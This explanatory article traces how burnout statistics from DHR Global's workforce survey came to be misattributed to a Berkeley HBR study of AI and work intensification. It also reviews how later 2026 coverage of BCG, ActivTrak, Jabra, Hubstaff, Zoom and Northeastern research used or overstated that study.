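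The researchers wanted companies to keep the benefits. Ye told Counts that the aim of an "AI practice" was "not to slow innovation" but to make productivity gains last, which assumes there are gains to protect. Forbes Bosnia's emphasis on productivity was therefore closer to the researchers' outlook than a headline about burnout machines. But voluntary use is a weaker reason for optimism than it seems, because Ye thought the employees' enthusiasm helped raise expectations. These employees were enjoying themselves, so they were less likely to complain early than people who resent extra work.

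## Statistics attached to the study that it never reported

Ranganathan and Ye did not count how many employees felt overworked or burned out, but websites attributed findings to their study that are not in the HBR article. Some reported that 83 per cent of workers in the study said AI had increased their workload, and that 62 per cent of associates and 61 per cent of entry-level staff reported burnout, compared with 38 per cent of top executives. Others wrote that burnout, anxiety and "decision paralysis" had risen sharply by the sixth month.

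### The survey with the same percentages

All four percentages appear in DHR Global's *Workforce Trends Report 2026* (2025), where they mean something else. DHR Global, an executive search firm, surveyed 1,500 white-collar workers, 500 each from North America, Europe and Asia. It published the results on 18 November 2025, before Ranganathan and Ye had finished their fieldwork.

| Figure | What DHR Global reported | What later pages made of it |
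| --- | --- | --- |
| 83% | Workers feeling at least some degree of burnout | Workers in the Berkeley study who said AI increased their workload |
| 62% | Associates whose engagement fell because of burnout | Associates, or "mid-level" staff, with burnout |
| 61% | Entry-level employees whose engagement fell because of burnout | Entry-level staff with burnout |
| 38% | Top executives whose engagement fell because of burnout | Top executives, or "managers", with burnout |

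DHR is the likely source, because three numbers matching for the same three ranks is much less likely to be a coincidence than one number matching. The match doesn't show who first mistook DHR's figures for Berkeley's.

Even a worker who feels slightly worn down could report "at least some degree" of burnout. In *DHR Global*, an article for the trade magazine IndustryWeek, Smith kept "some degree" in the headline and correctly reported the figures by rank.

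The survey gives little reason to blame AI for burnout. Respondents most often attributed burnout to overwhelming workloads (48 per cent), too many hours (40 per cent) and, as Smith adds, difficulty balancing work and personal life (37 per cent). AI may have contributed to some of those workloads, but DHR Global does not report anyone saying so. The share of workers with some burnout had barely changed from 82 per cent a year earlier. Where DHR did ask about AI, some of the results were positive, with 39 per cent of employees noticing productivity gains from it.

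### The earliest confusion

The meaning of the figures by rank had changed within about a day of the HBR article. The earliest version found is Decrypt's report, which survives in dated copies. One copy, *AI Promised to Save Time—Instead It’s Created a New Kind of Burnout* (2026), is on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC and is marked 06:28 on 10 February, without a time zone. A second copy on MEXC, online by 11 February, has the same wording.

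Decrypt credited the 83 per cent to DHR, but wrote that these people were "experiencing burnout" without saying to what degree. It then cited another survey before summarising the Berkeley researchers' remedy and quoting their conclusion. Immediately after that quotation, it wrote that "The data also showed a sharp gap by seniority" and gave 62, 61 and 38 per cent as the shares reporting burnout. It did not say whose data it meant, so anyone who had just read the quotation from Ranganathan and Ye would assume the data were theirs.

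Decrypt mistakenly reported reduced engagement as burnout, and made it easy for others to make a second mistake. Burnout and engagement are different measures, because a person can feel burned out and still be absorbed in the job. In DHR's survey, the technology industry had some of the highest burnout and also the highest engagement of any sector.

A reader could have caught Decrypt's mistake with arithmetic. The share for a whole group must fall between the lowest and highest shares among its parts. If 83 per cent of all respondents were burned out, but only 62 per cent of associates, 61 per cent of entry-level staff and 38 per cent of top executives, then the share in at least one other rank must have been above 83 per cent. DHR Global's report gives 55 per cent for vice-presidents, 48 for managers and 44 for directors, so the average across all ranks can't be 83. It could be 52, which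 is the share of all workers who told DHR that burnout reduced their engagement.

Decrypt seems to be the only established news outlet that printed the altered figures, and it did not explicitly credit them to Berkeley. No established outlet appears to have attributed the 83 per cent figure or the month-six rise to the study. Those claims circulated on personal blogs, a forum, and sites that sell courses or career advice.

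### How burnout became workload

The earliest dated page with the altered 83 per cent is *Berkeley Study Finds AI Increases Employee Workload Instead of Reducing It*, a summary of a few lines posted on a personal website on 9 March. It lists "83% of employees reported increased workload due to AI" as the first key finding and names HBR as the source. It also relabels associates as "mid-level" staff and top executives as "managers". The second change misstates DHR's own finding, which was 48 per cent for managers.

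DHR's 83 per cent, a figure about burnout, may have become one about workload through Decrypt's report. Decrypt cited it immediately before a 2024 Upwork survey in which 77 per cent of employees using AI said it had decreased their productivity and increased their workload. Someone condensing the two sentences could have attached DHR's number to Upwork's finding about workload. This is a guess, and no page shows it happening.

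If that is what happened, the description came from workplaces quite unlike the one in the Berkeley study. In *From Burnout to Balance*, their report on the Upwork research, Monahan and Burlacu (2024) found that 39 per cent of companies required employees to use AI, another 46 per cent encouraged it, and 81 per cent of top executives had increased their demands on workers in the past year. A mandate to use AI and a more demanding boss each give an employee a reason to report a heavier workload, and the Berkeley employees had neither, at least at first.

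The Interview Guys' *AI Burnout Is Real*, a careers article from March or later, went furthest, crediting all four percentages to the Berkeley research, which it called "a landmark HBR study". It used them to argue that there is a "seniority gap nobody is talking about", in which junior workers burn out more because they clean up drafts, check data and finish what the AI could not, while executives decide how the company will adopt it.

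The explanation is plausible, but the gap it explains is not a finding about AI. The gap is also inconsistent, since vice-presidents in DHR's survey reported more lost engagement than managers or directors did. The Interview Guys also supported the argument with the researchers' real words about fatigue and burnout, which makes the borrowed number look as if it came from the study too. It said those words described workers doing "hands-on AI management", but Ranganathan and Ye had written about workers in general.

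DHR's survey did find a large difference between ranks on AI. Among top executives, 74 per cent said generative AI had made them more engaged at work, compared with 27 per cent of entry-level employees. And 69 per cent of executives said their company had clearly explained what AI would mean for people's jobs, compared with 12 per cent of entry-level employees. A writer could have cited these figures unaltered as evidence that AI is more pleasant for people at the top of a company.

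### The rise in month six

Three undated pages make the claim about the sixth month, and its source is unknown. *AI Was Supposed to Save You Time. It's Burning You Out Instead*, from a site that sells AI courses, says, "By month six, reports of burnout, anxiety, and decision paralysis spiked." Moth, in *A Study Watched 200 Workers Use AI for Eight Months*, a post on a site for programmers, uses almost the same words and adds that "the study found" this. The forum thread on TianPan.co lists anxiety, decision paralysis and cognitive fatigue.

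The wording is too similar for the three writers to have chosen it independently, but it is hard to tell in what order they wrote. The first post in the thread describes the study as just published, which suggests February. Moth mentions the survey of nearly 6,000 executives that TechForge covered on 20 February, so Moth's post probably dates from mid-February or later.

DHR can't be the source this time, because it surveys workers once a year, which can't show what changed in a given month. Fortune is also an unlikely source. Moth and Fortune carry the same quotation from Rebecca Silverstein, but Fortune treated burnout only as a possibility. Someone may have misremembered the article, or an AI tool may have made up the claim while summarising the article. None of the three pages gives a reference that would settle the question.

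"Decision paralysis" may be a distortion of the researchers' warning about weakened decision-making, but it means being unable to decide, which is nearly the opposite of what worried them. They were concerned about people deciding too quickly, so they recommended pauses before major decisions.

To report a rise by month six, the researchers would have needed to ask similar groups of people the same questions at several points. Fieldwork began in April, so month six was September. If Ranganathan and Ye had spread 40 interviews evenly over eight months, they would have held five in September, and a "spike" could have meant that three people mentioned anxiety instead of one. They might have noticed such a change, but they did not report one.

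TianPan.co combined this claim with DHR's figures by rank. The thread's first post lists burnout among 62 per cent of associates, 61 per cent of entry-level workers and 38 per cent of top executives under the words "By month six of the study". It thus presents a one-time survey across three continents as a measurement taken in the sixth month at one American company. The thread's title instead describes the 62 per cent as the share of people with "unsustainable workloads".

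Other contributors to the thread then reasoned from the numbers. One called the gap between 62 and 38 per cent "the most damning number in this study" and thought it proved that the people making decisions about AI did not bear the consequences. Another reasonably asked whether AI had caused the burnout at all, since a company of 200 people was probably going through other changes. Even this contributor said the burnout data deserved to be taken seriously and did not ask where they came from.

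| Page | Date in 2026 | Who gets credit for the 83% | Who gets credit for the figures by rank | Month-six claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decrypt, copied by MEXC | 10 February | DHR, as burnout | Unclear | No |
| TianPan.co | Undated | DHR, as burnout | Berkeley | Yes |
| *AI Was Supposed to Save You Time. It's Burning You Out Instead* | Undated | DHR, as burnout | TechCrunch | Yes |
| Moth | Undated | Not given | Not given | Yes |
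| *Berkeley Study Finds AI Increases Employee Workload Instead of Reducing It* | 9 March | Berkeley, as workload | Berkeley | No |
| The Interview Guys | March or later | Berkeley, as workload | Berkeley | No |

No page in the table has both the month-six claim and the altered 83 per cent. Two of the three writers who repeated the month-six claim correctly named DHR as the source of the 83 per cent. The two errors therefore probably began separately.

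### Why the numbers were easy to believe

The researchers' "many" and "several" suit interviews in which people may not all answer the same questions, but they are awkward in a list of key findings. Fortune had room to quote an engineer in its news report, but a bullet point is shorter, and "83%" fits it better than "many workers".

A few numbers in the article also make the study sound more like a survey than it was. A reader who learns that it covered 200 people over eight months can easily imagine 166 of them, or 83 per cent, ticking a box. Early reports encouraged this impression by saying that the researchers had tracked or studied 200 employees. The first post on TianPan.co did the same. It also said that the study "wasn't a survey monkey questionnaire", but a few paragraphs later it gave figures that only a questionnaire could have produced.

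Many of these writers also cited statistics from other sources alongside the study. *AI Was Supposed to Save You Time. It's Burning You Out Instead* cites surveys by Upwork, DHR, the wellness company Wellhub and the recruiter ManpowerGroup within a few paragraphs. Anyone taking notes from such an article can easily attribute a number to the wrong source. The name HBR caused more confusion, because in March the magazine published a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 American workers that did report percentages. The Interview Guys discuss both studies, and a reader who remembers only "the HBR study" could mean either.

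### How to check a figure like these

The quickest check is to search the HBR article, or the full reprint by the American Association for Physician Leadership, for the number or for a phrase such as "decision paralysis". Searching for the number together with the word "burnout" on pages published before 9 February 2026 leads to DHR's report, which was online almost three months before the HBR article.

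Someone without access to the article can still check whether the study could have produced these percentages, because each must come from a whole number of people. With ordinary rounding, 62 per cent requires a group of at least 13 people (eight of 13), 61 per cent at least 18 (11 of 18) and 38 per cent at least eight (three of eight). The researchers would therefore have had to interview at least 13 associates, 18 entry-level employees and eight top executives, or 39 people in all. They reported a little over 40 interviews across five departments, so almost nobody in the middle of the company could have taken part. Eight top executives would also be a lot for a firm of about 200 people.

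The same test does not rule out the 83 per cent, since 34 of 41 people rounds to that figure. But Ranganathan and Ye describe no questionnaire that asked employees whether AI had increased their workload, and Counts, writing for their university, mentions only observations and interviews.

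## How the study was used from March to December 2026

In March, journalists began citing the Berkeley study to support stories about newer research. They often gave it a single paragraph, which left less room for qualifiers like "can" and "some". The first of these newer studies also appeared in HBR, on 5 March. It was a survey about a kind of mental fatigue that its authors called AI "brain fry".

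### The survey of "brain fry"

The survey came from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) puts the sample at 1,488 US workers in large companies. Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* adds that they all worked full time and answered in January 2026. HBR had not yet published the Berkeley article, so publicity about it can't have influenced their answers.

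The researchers defined brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 per cent of the AI users in the survey said yes when asked if they had ever experienced it. That figure includes people who had experienced it only once. The question also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge for themselves what had caused their fatigue.

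Workers whose AI tools needed close supervision reported 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload than those whose tools needed little. Fatigue was also higher among people who said AI had increased their workload, and among those who felt their organisation expected more of them because of AI. Of the workers with brain fry, 34 per cent actively intended to quit, against 25 per cent of the others.

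These results support part of the Berkeley account. BCG found more fatigue among people who work much like the multitasking employees at the company in the Berkeley study. But BCG questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the fatigue or the way of working came first. Someone who is already tired may find AI's output harder to check. BCG's website summary, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, says that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

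The survey's findings on burnout qualify the Berkeley warning. Workers who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15 per cent lower, but their mental fatigue was no lower. Isarta's *Brain Fry* reported that AI use did not appear to predict more burnout, and quoted one of the survey's authors, Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, as saying of brain fry, "When they take a break, it goes away." Some employees in the Berkeley study no longer found their breaks refreshing, so taking a break might not have worked for them.

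BCG's finding is compatible with the Berkeley warning because the two groups of researchers mostly described different uses of AI. BCG found lower burnout among people who handed dull work to AI, while Ranganathan and Ye concentrated on people who used it to take on more. The BCG authors write in the opening of the HBR article, reproduced in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), that some earlier studies found AI relieved exhaustion and others found it made burnout worse, "sometimes on the same populations".

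Some reporters explained the difference between burnout and brain fry but later confused the two. Search Engine Journal had a section headed "AI Can Also Reduce Burnout", but a few paragraphs later it concluded that AI may be "burning out" people in marketing jobs.

### A warning becomes a result

Rogelberg (2026) cited both the BCG survey and the Berkeley study in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, published in Fortune on 10 March. She used the Berkeley study to show that productivity gains seem to have a downside. She wrote that the larger workload at the company "subsequently led to more burnout" and "acted as a drag on workplace efficiency in the long run".

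Ranganathan and Ye had warned only of burnout and reported nothing about long-run efficiency. The closest statement to Rogelberg's is Ye's remark to Counts that an apparent boost "can become harder to sustain", a possibility that Rogelberg presented as something that had already happened.

In February, Quiroz-Gutierrez had kept the word "could" in a report for Fortune, along with the note that the research was in progress. Rogelberg dropped both, though the researchers had published no new data in the meantime.

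ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* also paired the two studies, and said that the intensification Berkeley found was "leading to cognitive strain and burnout". The headline of ITPro's February report had similarly said that teams were already facing higher levels of burnout, but the text of that report said that workers "risk burnout".

Neither publication pointed out that BCG's result on burnout was hard to reconcile with its own sentence about the Berkeley study. ITPro did report BCG's finding that automating routine tasks helps to reduce burnout. Rogelberg left it out, so her readers would have thought that the BCG and Berkeley studies agreed.

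She also wrote that people's self-reported productivity "plummeted" once they used four or more AI tools. Isarta reports that, on a scale from 1 to 5, the scores rose from 3.3 with one tool to 4.1 with three, then fell to 3.7 with four or more, still higher than with one. She credited the Berkeley researchers with an "antidote to AI brain fry", doing AI tasks in a set block of the day. They had suggested batching notifications, and had not written about brain fry.

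### Burnout factories in Sweden

On 1 August, Jacobs presented the Berkeley article as "new research" in Dagens PS, a Swedish business publication, although it was almost six months old. He wrote that the researchers warn companies against turning into "factories for burnout". The researchers did warn about burnout, but the factory metaphor is not theirs. The text describes these factories only as something companies risk becoming, but according to the headline, AI is already creating them.

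Jacobs accurately outlined the study's findings on wider jobs, interrupted breaks and multitasking. But he wrote that the researchers had followed around 200 employees, and he left out that nobody had to use AI. He also cited the Norwegian online newspaper Nettavisen, which had written about the study.

Jacobs added testimony from outside the study. Anine Aarvold Harto, a Norwegian systems developer, had told the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv that when a two-day task takes two hours, the remaining time isn't free, because "I'm just expected to produce more." Her account fits the later part of the Berkeley cycle, when expectations have risen, but offers little evidence about its voluntary start. Jacobs also mentioned Ky Decker, an American developer who resigned under growing demands for productivity.

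### What ActivTrak measured

By autumn, reporters were more likely to cite the Berkeley study alongside figures from ActivTrak. The company had by then published several sets of figures on the working day, which are inconsistent with one another.

| Published | What ActivTrak compared | Length of the workday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | AI users with other employees | 8 minutes longer for AI users |
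| March 2026 | All employees over time | Slightly shorter on average |
| Mid-2026 | AI users at different levels of use | 6 hours 46 minutes for the most advanced, 7 hours 5 minutes for the level below |
| October 2026 | AI users with non-users | 8.4 to 9.1 hours for users, 7.6 for non-users |

The eight-minute difference comes from ActivTrak (2025). A year later, Fortune quoted the company's new report: "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads." Employees' uninterrupted work sessions had become 9 per cent shorter, and they were multitasking more. These findings support the Berkeley researchers' description of a denser workday.

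Other results from the same research fit poorly with a story about burnout. Williams (2026) noted in *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads* that the average workday had become slightly shorter. ActivTrak reported that "burnout risk" had fallen by 22 per cent, to 5 per cent of employees, and that the share of overused employees had dropped from 12 to 7 per cent. These figures cover all employees, including those who don't use AI, so they can't show that AI protected anyone. Activity records are also a poor way to detect exhaustion or cynicism, because computers don't log feelings.

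In mid-2026 ActivTrak came close to rebutting the Berkeley account without naming it. Altemus (2026) wrote in *Moving Beyond the Hype*, on the company's blog, that people fear AI will lead to "a treadmill of overwork" and that the data suggest "the exact opposite". Her evidence was that the most advanced AI users had workdays 19 minutes shorter than users one level below them.

This is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The most advanced users made up 2 per cent of the 120,620 people in the data, and Altemus compared the length of their day only with that of other AI users. AI users as a whole had 17 more minutes of productive time a day than non-users, a small difference in the direction the Berkeley study would predict. Still, her figures suggest that people who use AI more do not always work longer. *ActivTrak CEO* (Farris, 2026) presented the same data to Fortune's readers in August.

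ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), which appeared on 29 October, suggested the opposite. Tech Times UK reported that it covered 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between 1 April and 25 September. Light users spent less than ten minutes a day on AI tools, regular users between ten and 45 minutes, and heavy users more than 45 minutes across at least five sessions.

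The headline figure is the difference between the longest average for AI users, 9.1 hours, and the 7.6 hours for non-users. These are workday spans, which run from a person's first recorded activity to the last, including any breaks. Someone who works from nine to five with an hour for lunch has a span of eight hours and works seven. If the same person leaves at three to collect a child from school and makes up the two hours from six to eight in the evening, the span grows to 11 hours but the work is still seven. A longer span can therefore occur without longer working hours, though it still matters because work spread across the evening can be hard to get away from.

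AI users may also have had longer days before they started using AI. Busy people have more reason to try a tool that might save them time, and some jobs involve both long days and a lot of software. Every group of AI users averaged at least 8.4 hours, which is at least 48 minutes more than non-users. This was true even of the light users, who used AI for less than ten minutes. Such light use is unlikely to have added that much time, so some of the 90 minutes probably reflects who uses AI. To find out how much, ActivTrak would need to follow the same people before and after they started.

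Heavy users did only 18 more minutes of work after hours than non-users. If they are also the group with the longest days, most of their extra time fell within scheduled hours, which seems different from the Berkeley study, where employees sent prompts in the evening. They switched between applications 1.1 times an hour, against 0.95 for non-users. Tech Times UK reported this as 15.2 per cent more, which is about one extra switch in a seven-hour day. This measure might miss most of the Berkeley employees' constant shifts of attention, since a programmer can switch between three agents in one window.

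Overall, the October figures weakly support the Berkeley observation that work spread into more of the day. They don't show that AI spread it.

### Ninety minutes in the headlines

The most careful coverage in November came from two reporters who also cited the Berkeley study. In *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day*, published in Gizmodo, Gil (2026) suggested that people with long days might be more likely to adopt AI, that AI might encourage people to take on more, or that sorting through poor AI output might take extra time. He presented the Berkeley research as separate from ActivTrak's figures and said that it "suggests" AI can lead employees to take on more work. He quoted Ye from her interview with Counts, so she was not commenting on those figures.

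Tech Times UK explained the next day that the figures were spans of time, "not necessarily hours of uninterrupted active work", and that they did not establish a cause. Like Gil, it used the Berkeley study as a possible explanation for the longer days. That is a reasonable use of an ethnography, but the explanation remains a guess because nobody knows whether ActivTrak's 9,140 people behaved like the 200 at the company Berkeley studied.

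Both reports still had headlines about people "working" up to 90 minutes longer, as did TechRadar's *'The goal can't simply be AI usage'* (Moore, 2026). The company encouraged this reading when its head of research, Gabriela Mauch, said that AI "contributes to longer workdays". A comparison of users and non-users can't show that AI caused the difference.

Wilkins, writing for Futurism on 8 November, named Gizmodo as the first to cover the analysis but left out Gil's caveats. He called the span an "active workday" and the difference "90 minutes more work". He attributed the range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours to heavy users alone, which hides the long days of people who barely used AI. He also wrote that workers "forced to adopt AI tools" were becoming less efficient over time. ActivTrak's analysis, as Gil and Tech Times UK describe it, does not compare forced users with willing ones or track anyone's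 efficiency over time. Wilkins did not mention the Berkeley study, in which employees used AI by choice.

### Where the saved time went

What people do with the time AI saves them is central to the Berkeley explanation, but ActivTrak's records can't show it. Several surveys in 2026 asked about this or about workload more generally. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026), in the trade magazine Human Resources Director (HRD), covered a survey by the headset maker Jabra. The time-tracking company Hubstaff published another in *AI Is Saving Employees Time* (2026), and Royle (2026) wrote about one by Zoom in Fortune. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest, a Northeastern University survey with respondents in all 50 states.

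| Survey | Respondents | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jabra, October | More than 6,000 knowledge workers worldwide | 85% did more of at least one type of work than a year before; 35% said some part of their work had shrunk |
| Hubstaff, October | 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs | 46% of AI users were expected to handle more; 26% put saved time into extra tasks |
| Zoom, March | More than 1,000 knowledge workers | 76% of AI users saved at least 30 minutes a day |
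| Northeastern, November | 38,375 US adults | 33% of workers used AI at least monthly and saved an hour or more a week |

Jabra's 85 per cent supports task expansion less strongly than it appears to. The survey covered at least five types of work, including planning, analysis and administration, and most people could probably name one that had grown in any year. A person who does more planning and less administration counts towards the 85 per cent even if their total work is unchanged. Jabra attributed the growth to AI and wrote that the time AI creates is "being reinvested" in more decisions and responsibilities, but the figures Tilo reported show only that people's work had changed while AI was spreading.

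In the same survey, 64 per cent of frequent AI users worked with colleagues more than they had a year earlier, against 25 per cent of those who used AI less. This is some evidence against the Berkeley researchers' concern that AI lets people work alone for longer. However, some of the extra collaboration could be the kind of help that engineers gave designers at the company the researchers studied. Jabra also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a product for meetings. Tilo presented the results as showing that AI adds to workloads and mentioned neither the Berkeley study nor these difficulties.

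TechRadar had run a similar headline on 1 October. In *'The real prize isn’t just doing more work; it’s redesigning work'*, Hale (2026) covered a report that AI was creating more work "for many". That phrase is no more exact than the Berkeley researchers' "many workers".

Hubstaff's poll is more useful because it separates what others expect of workers from what workers do with the time they save. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) led with the finding that 46 per cent of AI users said they were expected to handle more. This supports the part of the Berkeley cycle in which expectations rise. The poll gives less support to the rest of the cycle, because only 26 per cent said they put saved time into extra tasks, though respondents may have undercounted small tasks such as a prompt over lunch. Even so, Hubstaff concluded that the saved time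 was neither relieving employees nor increasing employers' output. The conclusion about output does not match the Berkeley study, which described a company where people were visibly producing more.

The main findings of Lazer and his colleagues don't directly address whether AI intensifies work, but their survey shows how unusual the company in the Berkeley study was. In the summer of 2026, 55 per cent of American workers did not use AI for work even once a month. Only 9 per cent saved eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Even if people tend to fill saved time with new tasks, most workers had little saved time to fill.

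Lazer and colleagues also found that time savings rise steeply with seniority. TechRadar's headline of 2 December suggests a similar divide. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reported that most ordinary workers disagreed. Neither result confirms or contradicts the Berkeley findings, but both are reasons to ask who in a company is describing AI's effects.

Zoom's survey comes closest to contradicting the Berkeley study. Royle wrote that "instead of taking on more tasks", most people who saved time were leaving their desks to run errands or exercise. Zoom sells AI tools, so it has an interest in this result, just as ActivTrak and Hubstaff have an interest in convincing employers that they need to measure work. The survey answers may still be true. A worker who goes to the gym at three and finishes a report at seven would tell Zoom that AI had freed up the afternoon,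 while ActivTrak would record a very long day.

Fortune published Royle's article on 25 March, 15 days after Rogelberg had told its readers that AI led to more burnout at the company in the Berkeley study. In December it ran the Zoom story again, under the headline *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks*.
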